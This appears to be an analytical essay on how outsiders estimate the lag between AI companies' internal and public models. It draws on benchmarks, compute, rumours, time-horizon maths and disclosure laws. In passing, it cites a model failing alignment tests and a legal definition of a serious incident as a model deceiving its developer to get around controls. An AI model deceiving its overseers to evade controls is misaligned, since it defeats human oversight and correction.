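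Specialized systems show most clearly that a strong result need not come from an unreleased general model. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal, by combining a language model with older search methods. Public chatbots were far worse at such problems. But the result gave outsiders no reason to think Google was hiding a better chatbot, because DeepMind had built the two systems for mathematics.

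OpenAI calls its Olympiad model and the model behind the Erdős result general-purpose, which makes the results more relevant to other work. Brown said the Olympiad team had found ways to improve models at tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and a long proof in ordinary language is one such task. The same techniques might help with a legal argument or a business report, but an Olympiad score doesn't measure that. When Hsu spoke to Scientific American, OpenAI was still working on applying them outside mathematics. In late October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added results in computer science and physics, but these were also theoretical.

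Companies also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. The others remained unsolved, but a person who hears only about Navier–Stokes might think the model can solve any famous problem.

The evidence would be much better if a developer tested its internal model on several unrelated kinds of work, gave its best public model the same tasks and budget, and published the failures. OpenAI's September chart compared two models on the same problems, and its October release gave the number of attempts, but both were about mathematics.

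### Security incidents and staff remarks

Some unreleased models came to public attention because of security incidents. Mills writes that such models caused several, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Staff sometimes say publicly that their company has something better than its released models. In late 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a podcast that the company had internal models at the level of Gemini 3, which Google had released in November, and that it expected to release them soon. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, which fits what Chen said, although outsiders can't be sure it was the model he meant.

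Chen's remark is easy to overrate. If OpenAI's internal models were only as good as Gemini 3, they were ahead of OpenAI's own products but no better than a model the public could already use. "At the level of" also doesn't specify which tests Chen had in mind. Google had just overtaken OpenAI on many benchmarks, so Chen had an obvious reason to reassure customers, investors and possible recruits.

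A remark deserves more weight if it is specific, outsiders can soon check it, and it does not help the speaker's employer. Saachi Jain's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed OpenAI's alignment tests is a good example.

### Leaderboards and product code

Developers sometimes test a model on public leaderboards under a false name. In late April 2024 an unknown model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It did well, and users speculated that it was GPT-4.5 or even GPT-5. About two weeks later OpenAI revealed that it had been testing GPT-4o. The model was faster and somewhat better than OpenAI's existing models, but a smaller improvement than people had imagined.

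An entry like this shows that somebody has a working model and is willing to let strangers use it, so release is probably near. It doesn't reliably show who made the model. Asking the model doesn't help, because models trained on text from other chatbots sometimes name the wrong company.

A high rank on a voting leaderboard can mislead too. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Voters on these sites favor answers they enjoy reading, so a model's rank only partly reflects its ability.

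Names found in the code of an app or website are weaker evidence still. They show that a developer was preparing for a product with that name, but the model may not be finished, and the company can rename or cancel it. Even direct access to a company's systems can be hard to interpret. Acharya and Delaney mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's xAI. Most of these may have been old versions or experiments, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from the number about how good the best model was.

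### Data centres and chips

Satellite images, building permits and chip sales help outsiders estimate the largest model a company could have trained. Suppose a company has a new data centre with 100,000 chips, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days. The run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 500 times as many as training Gopher took.

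This gives an upper limit only if the company has no other chips to add. The company might instead be using most of the data centre to answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments. After OpenAI's internal model started doing well at mathematics, the company used a lot of computing power to run agents, and nobody looking at the buildings could have distinguished that from training a new model.

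Computing power is also an imperfect guide to ability. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher using about the same computing power in training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Someone judging by OpenAI's growing stock of chips would have expected GPT-5 to take more.

The limit on a developer's computing power is most useful for ruling things out. If a rumoured model would have needed ten times the computing power its developer could have had, either the rumour is false or the developer has found a far more efficient method.

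### Rumours and false alarms

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. The story mentioned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve some math problems at the level of schoolchildren. Many people concluded that OpenAI was close to human-level AI and that this was why the board had dismissed Altman.

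The Verge soon reported, citing its own source, that the board had never received such a letter. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak" but didn't explain what Q* was. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had become known as Strawberry. Two months later OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and press reports identified it with Strawberry. So the rumour probably referred to a real and important project. Nobody has confirmed that the project played any part in Altman's dismissal or that it had brought OpenAI close to human-level AI.

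Comparing the reported ability with that of public models would have helped at the time. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4, which anyone could use, answered 92% of the questions correctly on a well-known test of school arithmetic, so solving such problems was not evidence that a model was more capable than the public ones. Researchers might have been excited because a small model could do it, or because the method looked likely to improve with more computing power, but the reports didn't establish either.

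One rumour was wrong in a different way. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's staff heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and Altman said they had heard that Anthropic's models were involved. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI learned that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had a solution to a version of the Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem.

By then the rumour had caused OpenAI to solve a real one. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. Rumours about unreleased models can therefore change what other companies do with their own. The original report was still false, though an outsider who saw OpenAI's announcement a week later might have thought it confirmed the rumour.

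### What Flyorov learned from silence

Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded from a lack of published papers that American and British physicists were secretly working on a nuclear bomb. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. While serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

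Flyorov was right about the American bomb project, but it wasn't the only reason for the silence. American physicists began withholding fission papers in 1940, well before their government committed to building a bomb, because they were afraid of helping Germany. Many had also moved to radar research, which would have stopped them publishing on fission too. The Soviet government had better evidence than missing papers, because its spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941.

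Flyorov's reasoning worked well because fission researchers normally published so much. They had produced nearly a hundred papers in the year after the discovery of fission, and he knew who the main authors were. When all of them stopped publishing at about the same time, that needed an explanation.

When an AI company says nothing about a new model, outsiders learn very little, because the company would probably be quiet whether or not it had one. DeepMind holds strategic papers for six months, OpenAI left the training method out of its GPT-4 report, and Anthropic trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

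If a company would want to announce a result, its silence may suggest that it doesn't have one. OpenAI and Alpöge published their most famous proofs within days. If another developer's model had solved a Millennium problem in the spring, the developer would probably have wanted people to know. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that are dangerous or embarrassing, or that help the company most while competitors don't know about them.

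The closest modern equivalent of Flyorov's discovery would be noticing that a group had stopped publishing on a subject it used to cover regularly, while its members stayed at the company and kept publishing on other subjects. Even then, the cause could be a new publication rule. When DeepMind introduced its embargo, papers on generative AI would have become scarcer for six months even if no group had discovered anything.

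### How far a sign should change an estimate

Probability theory helps explain why silence and a striking result differ so much as evidence. The strength of a sign depends on how much more or less likely it is if the company has an advanced model than if it doesn't. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has an unreleased model far better than any public one. The company then says nothing for several months. The outsider expects silence with probability 0.9 if the model exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. The new estimate is:

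(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%

The silence has raised the estimate by only nine percentage points. Now suppose that the company publishes a striking result instead. The outsider gives this a probability of 0.3 if the model exists, since most companies with such a model wouldn't happen to produce that result, and 0.01 if it doesn't:

(0.30 × 0.3) / (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.097 = 93%

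Even when the model exists, the striking result is much less likely than silence, but it is better evidence that the model exists because it would be very surprising if it didn't. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

| Sign | Probability if the model exists | Probability if it doesn't | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from a company that publishes little | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
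| Silence from a field that used to publish everything | 0.9 | 0.05 | 89% |
| A result that public models almost certainly couldn't produce | 0.3 | 0.01 | 93% |
| A result that a public model might produce with enough effort | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% |

The estimate depends heavily on the probability of seeing the result without an advanced model, which people are also most likely to get wrong. For the Olympiad medal, someone might have put it at 0.01 based on MathArena's first scores. After Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the problems with extra help, 0.1 would have been easier to defend.

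Forecasts don't directly give the chance of an event without a secret model. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. But they had already allowed for the possibility that some company had a secret model. If they thought such a model would help, their estimate of the chance without one must have been below 10%.

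Outsiders can also easily count the same evidence twice. Buckmaster and Alpöge heard in early September, according to Willison, that OpenAI had heard a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem. The rumour was about their own work. Someone with a friend at each company could have heard the story from both and thought that one source confirmed the other.

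## How to estimate how far the public view lags

A surprising proof or a leaked test score can show that a company has a better model than the ones it sells. To estimate how far behind the public usually is, outsiders need two numbers. The calendar lag is the number of months by which the best public model trails the best internal one. The capability gap is how much more the internal model can do at a given time. A three-month lag can mean a much larger gap when models are improving quickly than when they are improving slowly.

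The lag changes from week to week. Suppose a company finishes a better model every six weeks and releases each one four weeks later. The public has the company's best model for two weeks out of every six, and the previous model, which is six weeks older, for the other four. The lag therefore averages four weeks, which equals the release delay only because this company releases every model it finishes.

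### Turning months into ability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so it indicates the task's difficulty and not the model's working time, which is usually much shorter.

If the horizon doubles every T months, a lag of L months contains L/T doublings:

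gap = 2^(L/T)

If the doubling time T is seven months, a three-month lag is 0.43 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.35. If T is four months, the same lag is 0.75 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.68. If the best public model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the internal model could complete tasks of about 13 or 17 hours half the time, depending on T.

In 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months. Its January 2026 update put it at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, over the whole record (METR, 2026). Progress has been faster since 2023, and the most recent published figure is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) takes from MIT Technology Review. Four months is better for a current estimate because the whole-record figure includes the slower years before 2023.

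| Calendar lag | Gap if T = 7 months | Gap if T = 4 months | Gap if T = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.68 | 2.83 |
| 6 months | 1.81 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.28 | 8 | 64 |

There is some reason to include the last column, although nobody has published a doubling time of two months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR used an index of benchmark scores, so the finding doesn't show that the doubling time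 for task length has also halved. If it has, Anthropic would have to halve its delays to keep the gap the same size.

The formula is more reliable than the horizons behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error either way in a four-month doubling time would put the gap for a three-month lag between 1.60 and 1.78. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but dividing one horizon by another cancels any error that affects every model equally.

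Measuring the gap directly would be harder, even for someone with access to both models. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, but errors of that size could still easily hide a 1.68-fold difference.

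### What task length leaves out

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR expects time horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. Its older set of tasks also gave unreliable results above 16 hours, which is a problem when assessing the best models.

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An internal model could therefore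 be 1.68 times ahead on programming tasks but hardly ahead in choosing what to research next.

Ordinary office work may also show a smaller gap than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant error would cancel out, like the errors in METR's human times. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If task lengths in real use doubled only every eight months, a three-month lag would mean a gap of 1.30.

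Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The assumption works fairly well outside that range, so the formula is safer for models that can handle tasks of several hours than for those that were just getting past a few minutes.

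Some results can't go into the formula because they don't measure task length. OpenAI's internal model solved almost three times as many of a set of open mathematical problems as GPT-6 Astra did. That ratio compares success rates on one set of problems, so it can't be treated as a threefold gap in task length and converted into a lag of more than six months.

### Why averages of known delays are too low

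The simplest way to estimate the lag is to average the delays of models whose dates are known. The result will usually be too low, because the models with the longest delays are the least likely to have come out yet.

Suppose a lab finishes one model at the start of each month for a year, and its publication delays alternate between 2 and 14 months, starting with 2 months for the January model. By the end of December, outsiders have seen only the models from January, March, May, July and September. (The November model comes out the next day.) All five were published after 2 months, so outsiders could conclude that the lab always takes 2 months, but the average delay for all twelve models is 8 months.

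Statisticians call this problem truncation. Epidemiologists ran into it in the 1980s, when they used data from patients who already had AIDS to estimate how long HIV takes to cause it. People who would take ten years to fall ill were missing from the data.

Waiting corrects the average, but slowly. A year later, outsiders would have seen 11 of the lab's 12 models, with an average delay of about 7.5 months. The average would be right only once the last model appeared, 13 months after the end of the year in which the lab finished it.

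A quicker remedy is to use only models that the lab finished long enough ago for even the slow ones to have appeared. Suppose the slow models took 8 months instead of 14. At the end of the year outsiders would have seen seven models, five of them after 2 months and two after 8, for an average of 3.7 months. But only the models finished from January to April would have had the full 8 months to appear. Those four have an average delay of 5 months, which is the true average for the whole year. However, this estimate rests on only four models and ignores everything finished since April, although most people want to know about the latest models.

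One can also keep all seven models and correct for the missing ones. A 2-month delay could have been observed ten times during the year and was observed five times. An 8-month delay could have been observed four times and was observed twice. Each was observed in half of the possible cases, so the two delays get equal weight and the average is again 5 months. This method uses more of the data, but it assumes that the lab finished models at a steady rate and didn't change its habits during the year.

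The correction fails completely in the original example because a 14-month delay can't appear in 12 months of data. Someone would have to assume how many models had such a delay. Neither remedy helps with models that a company never mentions.

### Published estimates

There is no good direct measurement of the lag between internal and public models. One commentator suggested in September 2026 that it was two to six weeks for updates and one to three months for new pretrained models. With a doubling time of four months, internal models would be ahead by a factor of 1.08 to 1.27 for updates and 1.19 to 1.68 for new models. It makes sense that updates come out sooner, because a company can reuse much of its testing and many of its safeguards. GPT-5.5 seems to have come out about a month after its main training run, which fits these ranges. But any estimate based on released models leaves out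 those that are still unreleased, so the upper ends of the ranges are probably safer than the lower ones.

These figures are lower than the six months some observers assumed in 2025. Companies may have become faster, or the observers may just have been guessing.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates the lag from a graph in METR's assessment of Anthropic that included scores for some internal models. Two of them, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, or six if progress were half as fast.

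Anthropic's full lag is probably longer than three weeks, though. dprkay interprets the shared dates to mean that each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison measures what the company gained by more tuning, or gave up by releasing a different version, not how far ahead its best internal model was. The graph also includes a Model 4, which scored high enough that dprkay assumed it belonged to the larger Mythos family. The error bars are very wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

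Epoch AI has measured both the lag and the capability gap, but for a different comparison, between the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities.

The four-month lag depends on what counts as catching up. In its note on the method, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch counts an open model as caught up once there is at least a 5% chance that it is the better of the two. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months. The 8-point gap doesn't depend on such a rule, and its 90% confidence interval is 7 to 11. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months seems to understate the lag.

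Anyone estimating the lag between internal and public models has to decide what counts as catching up. If a public model narrowly beats an older internal one on some tests and narrowly loses on others, one person may think the public has caught up while another thinks it is still two months behind. Epoch's figures leave out unreleased models. The best open model must be further behind the best internal model than behind the best closed model on sale, unless the closed developers have released everything they have.

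### Is the lag growing?

Patel expects both the calendar lag and the capability gap to grow. His argument about the gap follows from the formula, because if progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months produces a larger gap. The gap could grow even if every company kept releasing its models as quickly as it does now.

Patel expects the calendar lag to grow because companies racing towards superintelligence will care less about today's sales and find releases less worth the work. In the dated cases, however, the lag has mostly shrunk. Customers waited 18 months for open access to GPT-3 and seven months for GPT-4, but apparently only about one month for GPT-5.5. The capability gap also shrank despite faster progress, from a factor of 2 for GPT-4 (seven months at a doubling time of seven months) to about 1.19 for GPT-5.5 (one month at a doubling time of four months).

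Truncation weakens this evidence. A model that finished training in March 2026 has had only nine months to appear. If another model finished that month and its developer is waiting as long to describe it as DeepMind did with Gopher, outsiders wouldn't know about it yet. This affects older models less, so some of the apparent decline could come from comparing a nearly complete set of old models with an incomplete set of new ones.

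Claude Mythos Preview also doesn't fit the decline. Anthropic's staff first used it about three and a half months before the launch of Claude Fable 5, a public model of roughly the same generation. That is a gap of about 1.8, nearly as large as GPT-4's. Since then, OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. If those pauses last, the lag will grow for the strongest models even if ordinary updates continue every few weeks.

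People who see the lag shrinking and people who see it growing may be looking at different models. An average over all releases gives most weight to updates, which are numerous and released with little delay. The lag between the best internal model and the best public one depends on the few models that companies hold back. The typical release delay has probably fallen since 2022. The lag between the best internal and public models probably rose during 2026, but the evidence for that rise is a handful of cases from two companies.

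Competition limits how far the lag can grow while companies still care about sales. If open models are four to six months behind the closed models on sale, a company that released nothing better for half a year could end up charging for a model no better than one its customers can download. Patel's prediction can come true only if companies stop caring about that risk. Price cuts, release dates and spending on customer products would be early evidence of whether they have.

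### What a hidden model does to a forecast

Forecasters usually start from the best result they know about. If a better model already exists, they start too low, and their forecasts can be out of date on the day they make them.

This happened with the MMLU forecasts, which averaged 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. The contest began in August 2021, and Rae and colleagues give the averages as of September. The best pre-Gopher score in their table was 48.9%, by UnifiedQA, a smaller model tuned to answer questions, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 8 points by the following June.

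Gopher, which scored 60.0%, had finished training eight months before the contest began. A straight line between the two forecasts reaches 60.0% in about December 2022, two years after Gopher finished training.

If the forecasters had known Gopher's score and still expected a gain of 8.2 points by June 2022, they would have predicted 68.2%. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March, so they would have missed by less than a point instead of more than ten. The close match is partly luck. Forecasters who knew about Gopher might have expected faster progress and guessed too high, or thought that DeepMind had used up the easy gains and guessed too low. But their starting point alone was wrong by 11 points, about as much as their forecast was.

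Hidden models don't explain every bad forecast from that contest. The same forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model that month got about 50%. Reading the Gopher paper early would hardly have helped them, and might have led them to lower their predictions. Rae and colleagues found that larger models improved much less in mathematics than in most other subjects, and they doubted that size alone would lead to a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical reasoning.

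Delays can also distort a trend without hiding any particular model. METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. If every model came out three months after training, the line would be shifted by three months but have the right slope. Delays that change over time distort the slope. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 came out 37 months apart, but their main training runs ended about 43 months apart, because GPT-4 was released much longer after training than GPT-5.5 was. Based on those two models, a doubling time of four months by release date would be about 4.6 months by training date. A three-month lag would then mean a gap in horizon of a factor of about 1.56 instead of 1.68.

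## What laws, company reports and outside testers reveal

Outsiders would have less need to estimate the lag if developers had to report the models they keep to themselves. A few reporting duties now exist, but most apply only once a model is released, so they reveal little about a model that never leaves the company. The best-known disclosure of such a model was made under a company's voluntary policy.

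### How the public learned about Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company did not plan to release. According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

Anthropic publishes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks. It added them to the policy in February 2026 to assess the risk "across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026), which evidently includes models that only its staff use. A new report comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so the timing depends on the calendar.

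Each report covers events up to a set date. For the August report that date was 15 July, and staff were already using Model 2 heavily by then, so the model's publication delay was at least 30 days. The delay was probably some weeks longer because, as thezvi describes, Anthropic had first tried the model in a limited internal deployment, in places with better controls.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview suggests an upper limit on the delay for Model 2. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview "our most capable frontier model to date". If that statement covered unreleased models, Model 2 was not yet finished, and the public learned of it at most 129 days after its training ended. A delay of one to four months is close to the ordinary range for released models. The 129-day limit would be too low if Anthropic was comparing Mythos Preview only with models it had already described,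 or if Model 2's main training run ended before April and later tuning accounts for its lead over Mythos Preview.

With less fortunate timing, the wait would have been much longer. Suppose reports come out every R months and each covers models up to a date w months before publication. A model that staff start using just after that date goes undescribed for R + w months. If models arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is R/2 + w months. When w is one month, quarterly reports give a longest wait of four months and an average of two and a half, while half-yearly reports give a longest wait of seven months and an average of four. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven.

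Anthropic can also update its assessment of a single model between reports, as it did for Mythos Preview in April. But even a report published on schedule can be out of date. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. By the time the public could read about Model 2, Anthropic was selling a model that the report did not cover.

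### What the disclosure left out

Anthropic's comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The same LessWrong post quotes the company calling Model 2 "more capable than Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others". Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of a general AI capabilities index, which thezvi translates into roughly a month of progress. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, adds that this figure is based on limited data and has a wide margin of error.

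Model 2's lead was much larger on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. A model has to find each problem's underlying cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a system that could replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

Model 2 solved about 282 problems and Mythos 5 about 226. The difference of 56 is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates Model 2's lead in everyday work. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and Mythos 5 could presumably have solved most of those too. CoBench also measures the kind of work Anthropic was using Model 2 for, so a model tuned for Anthropic's researchers would do better on it than on a general index.

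Anthropic did not fully explain why it never intended to release Model 2. Its remark to Axios about exploratory versions also leaves open how many other such models there are. Thezvi suggests that the model may be too specialized for customers, too dangerous to release or too useful to rivals. It might also have sold poorly, since it was another expensive model with a small lead and businesses were spending only 11.4% of their model budgets on Fable 5, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that 吕 cites.

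Data generation is another reason to want more detail. If Anthropic trains its next models on text that Model 2 wrote, customers will be using some of Model 2's work without ever having access to Model 2 itself. They would be unable to tell which of a new model's behaviors came from that text.

Anthropic also redacts parts of its risk reports. For the April update on Mythos Preview, it showed the redacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and promised it to some outside reviewers. It asked all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. Reviewers can object if they think Anthropic has hidden too much, but readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

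Readers can see that a redacted report is missing something, but they can't see when Anthropic has left out a model altogether. Anthropic had an interest in revealing Model 2 because the company was about to list on the stock market. 吕 argues that disclosing a stronger unreleased model showed investors that Anthropic was still at the frontier. This can't fully explain the report, which also describes several embarrassing safety failures, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic would be as forthcoming about a model that made it look weak.

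Anthropic can also change the rules. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and the July text, version 3.4, was still the newest listed in December (Anthropic, 2026). Future versions could allow more time between reports or let the reports cover fewer models.

### California and New York

Two imaginary models help show what the laws add. Both finish training on 1 January 2027 after more than 10²⁶ operations, and their developer earns billions of dollars a year. The developer uses the first model internally for a year before releasing it on 1 January 2028, while the second never leaves the company.

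California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and any restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

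Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone else to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release to customers therefore counts, so the developer can't put off the report by starting with 20 chosen companies. Even heavy internal use does not count. Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a violation if the model was above the threshold.

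The public would thus hear about the delayed model by 1 January 2028. The developer would not have to say when training ended, so it could describe a year-old model without revealing the model's age. The model that never leaves the company would need no transparency report. DeepMind's Gopher is a historical example of a model that was never released, although the law would not have covered it anyway because its training took about 160 times less computation than the threshold.

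SB 53 does address internal use elsewhere. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Both imaginary models could therefore appear in four summaries during 2027.

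The office may still not learn much about either model. The law requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, but not to list their models, date them or compare them with their public ones. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request. Anthropic would have had much the same duty for Model 2, and the state could have learned something about it before August without outsiders noticing.

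Developers must report serious incidents to the office separately, within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty covers unreleased models, but the public gets only an annual summary from the office, starting in 2027, with the details anonymized and combined.

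The law also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they work on assessing or managing critical safety risks and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the law. Keeping a strong model secret is by itself neither a danger of that kind nor a violation, so this protection would not cover an employee who simply thought the public should know about the model.

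New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it too requires public reports when a model is deployed. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a requirement that large developers register with the state. The register covers companies and would not show how many models each one has. New Yorkers would learn about as much as Californians about both imaginary models.

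California also requires large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking their own framework. If a company promised in its framework to describe internal models within a month, the state could enforce that promise, but companies don't have to make it.

### The European Union

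The duty to report begins earlier under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

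For a large run, that deadline can fall long before training ends. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each working at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passes 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so the two weeks end by day 17 of a 90-day run. For the delayed model, that would be in October 2026, more than 14 months before its release. Developers plan such runs in advance, so they normally know even earlier that they will cross the threshold.

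The public would not necessarily find out then. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could argue that the existence of an unannounced model is such a secret. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes the computing power and training time, which would help outsiders date a model. The developer must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it.

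The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another provision exempts research and testing before that point. A developer that fully intends to sell its model in Europe should notify early, because the two-week rule would make little sense otherwise, but one that says it hasn't decided has a better argument for waiting.

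The model that never leaves the company would probably be exempt from notification, though this is disputable. Under the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that "are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and don't affect people's rights. Writing test questions for researchers would fit that description, but writing most of the training data for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe might not. Model 2's data generation could fall on either side, depending on how much of the data went into products.

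An internal model could also go unnoticed if it came from the same main training run as a public one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life cycle, so a company that had already notified the Commission about the public model might regard a better-tuned internal version as covered. The Commission would then know that the underlying model existed, but not how capable the internal version had become.

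### The American rule that ended in January 2025

The US government briefly had a rule that depended on training alone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing or planning certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover current and planned training, protections against model theft, and safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

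In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover plans for the next six months. The government would then have heard about both imaginary models before their training began, whether or not the developer ever released them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the quarterly rule.

The public would not have seen these reports, so the change affects what the government knows more than what the public knows. An official might have been able to say whether companies were holding back much better models, but outsiders would still have depended on leaks and published results.

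The table shows how each rule would apply to the two imaginary models if the American order were still in force and every developer followed a policy like Anthropic's.

| Rule | Model released after a year | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State office gets summaries of any internal-use risk assessments; public gets a report by the day of release | State office gets the same summaries; public gets no report on the model |
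| New York's RAISE Act | Public gets a report by the day of release | Public gets no report on the model |
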